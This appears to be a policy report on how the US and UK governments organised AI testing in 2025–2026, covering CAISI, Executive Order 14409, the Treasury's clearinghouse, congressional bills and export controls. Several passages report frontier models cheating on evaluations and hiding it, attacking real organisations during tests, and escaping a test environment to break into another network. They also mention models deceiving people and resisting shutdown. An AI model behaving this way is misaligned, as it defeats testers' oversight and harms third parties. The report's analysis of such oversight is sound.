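The largest change was that Lutnick qualified which risks the tests should cover. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would escape its operators, and the evidence might arrive too late to be useful. The words "such as" left CAISI some room to test for other risks, but a cautious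 manager would probably read the list as a set of priorities.

CAISI was also still subject to Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had made the institute responsible for testing whether models could act maliciously on their own. Trump did not replace the memorandum until June 2026, so for a year CAISI formally had a duty that the Commerce secretary's list of its tasks left out.

### Whether work on loss of control continued

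In Britain, research on how to make AI systems act as their developers intend continued and grew. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The money came from the British and Canadian governments and from companies and charities. The institute also kept its own researchers on the subject.

The clearest evidence comes from the British institute's tests in the summer of 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), published two weeks later, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests.

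Both findings came from testing AI on computer security, the kind of work the renaming was meant to favour. A tester measuring how well a model can hack has to give it tools, a target and some freedom, and under those same conditions it may ignore instructions. Misuse and loss of control are therefore harder to separate in a laboratory than in a list of official duties. The second finding is also uncomfortable for the institute, because the attacks arose during its own tests.

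These episodes are still far from a system that nobody can stop. Cheating on a test is a failure to follow instructions, and the testers evidently found out. But the cheating matters for the institute's other results, because a model that cheats may appear more capable than it is, and one that conceals what it did is harder to supervise.

In the United States, Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI included looking for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor in a Chinese model is a security problem in the ordinary sense, because somebody put it there. CAISI's remit did not mention American models that developed bad behaviour during training.

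CAISI's staff nevertheless did some work on the subject. The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Staff also approached the subject through incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by one NIST and one CAISI employee, quotes the instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to prepare for AI systems that fail in critical services. By late 2026 NIST had published key practices for dealing with incidents while developers are still training and testing a model. A model has no customers at that stage, so the usual response to misuse, keeping dangerous customers out, does not help.

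### The argument over the change of name

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the day the British institute changed its name, argues against the change. In English, "safety" concerns harm in general, while "security" usually implies an attacker. People speak of aviation safety because an aircraft can fail without anyone intending it. The advocacy group thought the British institute would now limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to ignoring the condition of a plane and worrying only about the pilot. It pointed out that AI had already deceived people strategically and resisted shutdown in tests, and that a malfunction in a power grid or a financial market could be devastating.

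The tests of 2026 show that this forecast was mostly wrong about the British institute. It was more accurate about the United States, where the official tasks do concentrate on hostile actors. The group did not much mind if the US government copied the name, provided that the American institute kept working on technical failures as well as misuse.

Critics concerned with discrimination, surveillance and other effects on people's rights lost more clearly. Kyle expressly excluded bias. The American list of tasks does not include it, and it had no obvious place in CAISI's evaluations. Security did crowd out these harms, in that officials removed them from the work. It is less certain that a safety institute would have done much about them. Schiff found that American agencies gave them fairly little space even before 2020, when nobody was competing for the attention.

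Defenders of the new names argued that the work mattered more than the label. Hogarth said the British institute had focused on security from the beginning. The membership of the taskforce's board supports this, though the government had also listed effects on society among the first subjects for testing. In the United States, MacKenzie presented the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* and credited support from both parties. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the office to survive and so had a reason to describe the change favorably.

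This defence is stronger for the American institute. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked the Biden executive order to which the institute owed its existence. Officials who wanted to keep the testers had to describe the work in terms their superiors could accept, such as protecting the country from hackers and Chinese models. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived. But nobody can know what would have happened if the institute had kept its old name, and the administration closed other offices that worked on security, including Homeland Security's weapons-of-mass-destruction office. The defence is weaker for the British institute, because its government was not hostile to it. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, or to describe work that was already mostly about security.

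Other governments made similar choices. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Money and staff

The two bodies differ most in resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from that November, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, although Britain's AI industry is far smaller. The British institute had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025. The American government has published no comparable figure, and the Associated Press calls the centre "tiny".

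A budget of $10 million buys little in this field, because experienced AI researchers can earn more in a company than several senior civil servants combined, and testing also requires computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that Commerce needs. It proposes a laboratory that the department would sponsor and an outside organisation would run, an arrangement the government already uses for much of its defence research. Its reasons for having the laboratory include enforcing export controls and protecting intellectual property, so it too justifies technical capacity partly on security grounds.

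### CAISI in 2026

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, counting an acting director. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed Burns after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February in a dispute over safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

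Chris Fall took over the same month. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Burns's removal also shows a difficulty for any government tester, since the people best able to examine frontier models have often worked for a company that builds them.

On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of new models. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities. It could now test models from five of the leading American developers before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and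 Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. This helps testers measure what a model can do, since a refusal may hide a dangerous skill that a determined user could still draw out.

Four weeks later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the classified testing of models' hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order gave CAISI only a consultative role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

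The pause did not stop all of the work. In July CAISI and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST also lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai that came out after the order. All the models it lists by name since the 2025 renaming are Chinese, so the pause may have mattered mainly for American ones, leaving a large gap for people who want to know how safe American products are.

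#### The case for a civilian tester

OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a fuller case in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He praised the National Security Agency's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish where possible. He argued that companies trusted CAISI's experts and that outside researchers could build on open findings. CAISI's reports had also drawn attention to security flaws in Chinese models.

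Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share an assessment with developers. But an engineer who has to repair a model needs to know what went wrong, and CAISI can explain an unclassified result without first checking the engineer's clearance. Companies also have a self-interested reason to prefer CAISI, since it cannot punish them.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick withdrew the restrictions after the company added safeguards, which CAISI was responsible for checking. CAISI's technical opinion mattered in this case because another part of the department could refuse permission.

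By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, this followed Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. NIST still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the demonstrable risks on which the centre should focus, and the new name did not bring a new emphasis on machines beyond human control.

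Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could happen. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

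### The bills that would settle ownership

CAISI exists because the Commerce Department decided to have it, so a commerce secretary can rename it, as Lutnick did, or move its work elsewhere. Several members of Congress have proposed assigning responsibility for that work by law, but they disagree about which department should have it.

| Proposal | Responsible body | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
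| Obernolte's bill on CAISI | Commerce Department | A legal basis for the centre and $20 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, with independent auditors | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports from large developers |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | A testing programme that covers loss of control |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Department of Homeland Security | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and power to order shutdowns |

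The first of these got furthest in committee. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, since an authorisation only permits spending.

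Obernolte's bill would make CAISI permanent but give it no power over developers. Developers' duties are the subject of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Its backers include Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that this draft would also have written existing programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years.

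The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists published descriptions of models, risk management plans, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. The incident prompted an attempt to add loss of control to an existing bill, much as Kingdon would expect.

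Trahan defended the choice of the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Trahan as wanting AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than buried in the national security apparatus. Opponents of the measure objected less to Commerce than to the override of state laws, which some safety advocates and Democrats disliked.

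Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, preferred the Energy Department. Their bill would have the department test advanced AI and assess the risk of harmful incidents, expressly including loss of control. The version they introduced in September 2025 would have required developers to take part before deploying an advanced model and fined violators at least $1 million a day. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that a law would ensure it continued.

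The Energy Department has secure computers, weapons scientists and far more money than NIST. It also helps build AI through the Genesis Mission, and much of its most relevant knowledge is secret. Commerce has the opposite strengths, though it too promotes the industry it would test. Congress could pass both bills and have one department run open tests and the other classified ones, but it would need to say whose judgment prevails when they disagree. A mandate to test for loss of control would be new for either department, and its value would depend on whether the tester could delay a release.

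None of this had become law by early December 2026. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a "hoax". Trump then asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but did not explain how the government would check that they complied.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027, when bills that have not passed will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can still veto whatever the new majority passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act and that the states should not take the lead on a technology so important to national security and foreign relations.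 Republicans may vote for a bill only if it overrides state laws, the provision that some Democrats like least.

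## The National Security Agency and the Treasury after Claude Mythos, 2026

By the end of 2026, Congress had still not decided which department should test advanced AI. For one danger, hacking, the White House had taken eight weeks that spring to give the leading roles to the National Security Agency (NSA), which already had some responsibility for such tests, and the Treasury, which had played almost no part in AI policy.

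### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

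Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It expected attackers to have a comparable model soon and wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws first. The company also suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might eventually be "the ideal home" for such work.

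Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound formidable, but the three flaws it described were real enough for the software's maintainers to patch. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already almost as capable by late May, judging by tests from OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute. One company's restraint could therefore delay the spread of such capabilities only briefly.

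### Why the Treasury took the lead

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* counts five chief executives, all from banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system.

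Bessent was acting on the Treasury's long-standing duty to look after the security of the financial sector. One of its offices shares information about cyber threats with banks and helps coordinate the response to attacks. Banks use much of the same software as everyone else, so a flaw in a common operating system can expose many of them at once. That made the problem part of Bessent's job, whether or not he had a view on catastrophic AI risk.

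He was soon pressing for faster action on critical infrastructure in general, not only banking, according to Horizon, which notes that few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier. His involvement had begun shortly before the announcement, when he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models.

The choice of the Treasury puzzled some people in the industry. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that one source could not see what expertise the Treasury had, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST usually led the government's work on software flaws. But CISA was badly short of staff, while the Treasury had a cabinet secretary, Bessent, who wanted the job. He had the persistence of Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, though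 there is no sign he had a solution ready before April.

### The fight over the draft order

Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting. Kahn, citing The Washington Post, describes heated arguments over who should test models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead on testing through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted the work for themselves. CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information, and some of the security agencies knew more than they did about advanced hacking.

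The advisers also disagreed about how much power the government should have. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Yet the White House had reportedly already used a similar power to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5 without the same scrutiny.

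The May draft of the order would have let companies submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and some of the executives he had invited were already on their way when he called off the ceremony. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had reportedly signalled that week that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also spoke to Trump.

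Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend. Trump's remarks fit the lobbying account better. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

His party was divided on the subject. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted government testing and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its poll probably deserves somewhat less weight, but the margins are large.

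Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that they persuaded Trump he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and that executives at several of the largest AI companies had made the same point. On the evening of 1 June, Trump approved a revised text that changed the review period to 30 days, and he signed it the next day.

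| Participant | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Keep the lead on testing, through CAISI | A consultative role |
| Intelligence agencies | Take over the testing | The NSA's director decides which models count as dangerous |
| Bessent | Fast action to protect finance and infrastructure | The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws and helps to design the tests |
| Hassett | Approval before release, as for medicines | Rejected |
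| Sacks | A short review and no licences | Both |

How much Sacks won at the last minute is less certain. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing a source familiar with the talks, credits him with the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models. It adds that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause against licensing. But Kahn and Nextgov both describe the May draft as already voluntary, and WIRED's sources saw few substantive changes apart from the number of days. The cut from 90 days to 30 is the only concession clearly made between the two versions.

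### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The central part of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a sequence of steps for handling a new model.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult Cairncross, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department, but need not consult the Treasury or Commerce.
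3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early use of the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

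Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model. Fortune (2026) and other outlets described it as a review before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access and did not define who can be a partner. A developer and the government could in principle keep a model from the public permanently.

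Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. He gave up less than this suggests. Just Security argues that no president could have imposed such a licence without a law authorising it, and the order cites none. The order also left other legal powers in place, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against two of Anthropic's models.

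*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view. It argues that any workable compulsory system would first need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous. Sacks had warned Trump about much the same possibility.

#### The clearinghouse

Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with Cairncross, the NSA and CISA. If models can find thousands of flaws, several companies may waste effort on the same one, and software maintainers may not be able to repair them all at once. The clearinghouse coordinates the searches, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which patches come first.

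Gold Eagle, the administration's clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, was already operating when officials announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary, and GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the program's success depends on whether companies trust the government enough to share what they find. A company that reports an unrepaired flaw is giving the government information that could be used to attack the company's customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a federal store of such information would attract attackers.

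The Congressional Research Service also found that Trump had provided no new money for any of this, so agencies had to use their existing budgets. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work or how many people they had.

### The memorandum of 5 June and the AI Security Center

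Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's memorandum. It gave the NSA's AI Security Center the job of helping willing companies protect their models and data centres from theft. The centre may help companies vet their employees, defend their buildings and computers, and test attacks on their systems. It may also join security research that no company could do alone.

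The centre belongs to the part of the NSA that works with defence contractors and other private companies, so it already had a way of dealing with industry. It also reportedly worked with CAISI on testing models. According to Horizon, staff at the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, are studying how to use leading commercial models safely on the government's most secret systems. The two organisations announced the work internally, and the centre is providing technical help.

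NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing loss of control where it requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Roughly, a steerable system follows changes of instruction. The Defense Department is a very large customer, and a developer that builds these properties into a model for the military might well keep them in the version it sells to everyone else. But the department could also buy a specially adapted version.

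### What the NSA brought to the work

The NSA was a less surprising choice than the Treasury. Biden's memorandum had already assigned it classified testing of models' hacking abilities. It has some of the government's best hackers, who can tell a routine flaw from one that would open a well-defended network. They also work in a classified setting, where they can compare what a model finds with flaws and methods the government has not disclosed. Testers may need that comparison to tell whether a finding is new, just as the nuclear laboratories compare a model's answers with secret weapons data.

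The National Security Agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands Cyber Command and oversees the security of classified and military networks. If a test reveals a new kind of attack, he can act on it directly in those networks, but he has no comparable authority over Anthropic or OpenAI.

The NSA also spies on foreign computers, and unrepaired flaws can help it do so. An agency with both jobs may be tempted to keep quiet about some of the flaws a model finds. Putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse may help, because the Treasury has a strong reason to want banks' software repaired. The NSA is only one of the offices the Treasury consults.

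### What the order left out

Trump's order covers only hacking, whereas Biden's 2023 definition also covered models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or evade human control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model under Trump's order unless it was also good at hacking.

Officials were responding to a threat to software, so they gave the work to offices that protect software and banks. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a similar shock in biology soon, although many others doubt it. Different offices would have to respond to that, and Congress had just closed Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

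Loss of control is harder to separate from hacking. A model that can break into other computers is also harder to keep inside its own, so the NSA's threshold would probably catch many of the models most able to escape. But testing how well a model hacks on request gives little evidence of what it will do without being asked.

In July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so, according to a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The models were still internal, and under the order the government may see a covered model only in the last 30 days before trusted partners get it. A developer could therefore take part fully and still have such an accident months before the government sees the model.

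### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. An official confirmed soon afterwards that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had received it or when companies would start using it.

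On 3 August, two months after the order, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand sent nine questions to Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and three other senior officials. They asked what standards the government applied to models and under what law, whether outside experts could help with the benchmark, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials would tell a single successful jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. In one question, they listed seven offices and asked which of them made the decisions.

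The senators supported action against misuse and "misalignment in the models themselves", and wanted Congress to write the rules into law. Their main complaint was that customers who fear Washington may suddenly cut off an American model have a reason to choose a Chinese one.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks, among other things, whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a good deal to the British AI Security Institute. Industry had raised the same question in May, when the review period was still 90 days.

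#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight by Congress or the public. The group also argued that it could not rely on the administration's good faith, because the administration had already punished an AI company for refusing certain uses of its technology.

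The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, which the government refused in full on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the 60 withheld pages.

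| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

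Officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The day after the first message, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration, and quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

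The index also suggests that officials chose the partners from confidential customer lists that companies sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's small office therefore seems to have been an important gatekeeper in practice, although the order covers the NSA in more detail. The index cannot establish how much the NSA did, because Protect Democracy did not sue the Defense Department. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

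Companies meanwhile continued to run their own access schemes. On 6 October Anthropic announced that it would move its Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals who qualify can use its newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the usual blocks on hacking.

### Secrecy and outside assessment

The NSA has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it were published, foreign governments could work out which attacks American testers know how to detect. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known threshold. Publishing a list of trusted partners would show hackers whose computers to attack to get an unreleased model.

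These reasons apply much less to the framework. A seven-page document on how companies take part presumably contains some material that would be harmless to publish, such as deadlines and how to appeal. The government said in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. That may be true of these seven pages, but officials could have written a public procedure and put the sensitive details in a classified annex.

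Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Small AI companies and independent researchers cannot learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it evenly. This is a practical worry because officials treated Mythos and GPT-5.5 differently in the spring. They may have had a sound reason, but without published rules outsiders could not check.

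The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge each model against it, so no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though officials would still make the final decision. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

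This would add time to a review that Sacks had fought to shorten. The assessors would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Defense Department funds many of these centres and the NSA is part of the department. They could still find technical errors, but they might hesitate to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

The federation also proposes that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software. This looks like the easier of the two reforms because it would not disclose the tests or the partners' names. It would also let a small hospital or bank find out whether it had any chance of getting access.

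## Export controls: from chips to the models themselves

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export-control law, which it had been applying to AI chips for nearly four years.

### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before civilian items with possible military uses go abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS lists many items by number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

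If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign person in its California office, US export regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The regulations also continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States, so the first buyer may need a licence to pass it on.

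BIS imposes most of these requirements through published rules. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. Under the version of this power that concerns weapons of mass destruction, Commerce may send the letter when it finds that a transaction could contribute to developing such weapons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This makes sense when, for example, intelligence suggests that a vacuum pump, harmless in most factories, is going to a secret enrichment plant. Officials have little time to stop the shipment and good reason not to publish what they know.

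Commerce later used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

A letter takes effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. It can also need fewer approvals. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not necessarily go through the same process, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that ignores a letter risks criminal and civil penalties. Commerce could therefore already restrict an AI model within a day, without a vote in Congress.

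### From chips to weights and back to chips

In late August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD limiting their exports, and the public rule followed on 7 October. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and components for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and it applied to China and other highly controlled countries. In November 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for chips to companies with headquarters in those countries, wherever the company's buyers were located. Some exporters were apparently overlooking this requirement by May 2026, when BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

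The first attempt to control models came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries:

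| Tier | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Almost no restriction | Companies based there could store them in secure data centres |
| Most other countries | Limits that a government or company could raise by accepting conditions | Only companies based in the first tier could store them, under strict security standards |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | No exports | No exports |

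The control on weights used the same measure as Biden's 2023 executive order, the amount of computation used in training. It exempted models whose weights were already public, because licensing can do little to restrict a file that anyone can download.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS called the rule too complex and bureaucratic. Seven Republican senators had warned in April that the limits would push other countries towards cheap Chinese alternatives. BIS then relaxed the chip controls on China itself. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licences to export Nvidia's H200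 and similar chips with case-by-case review.

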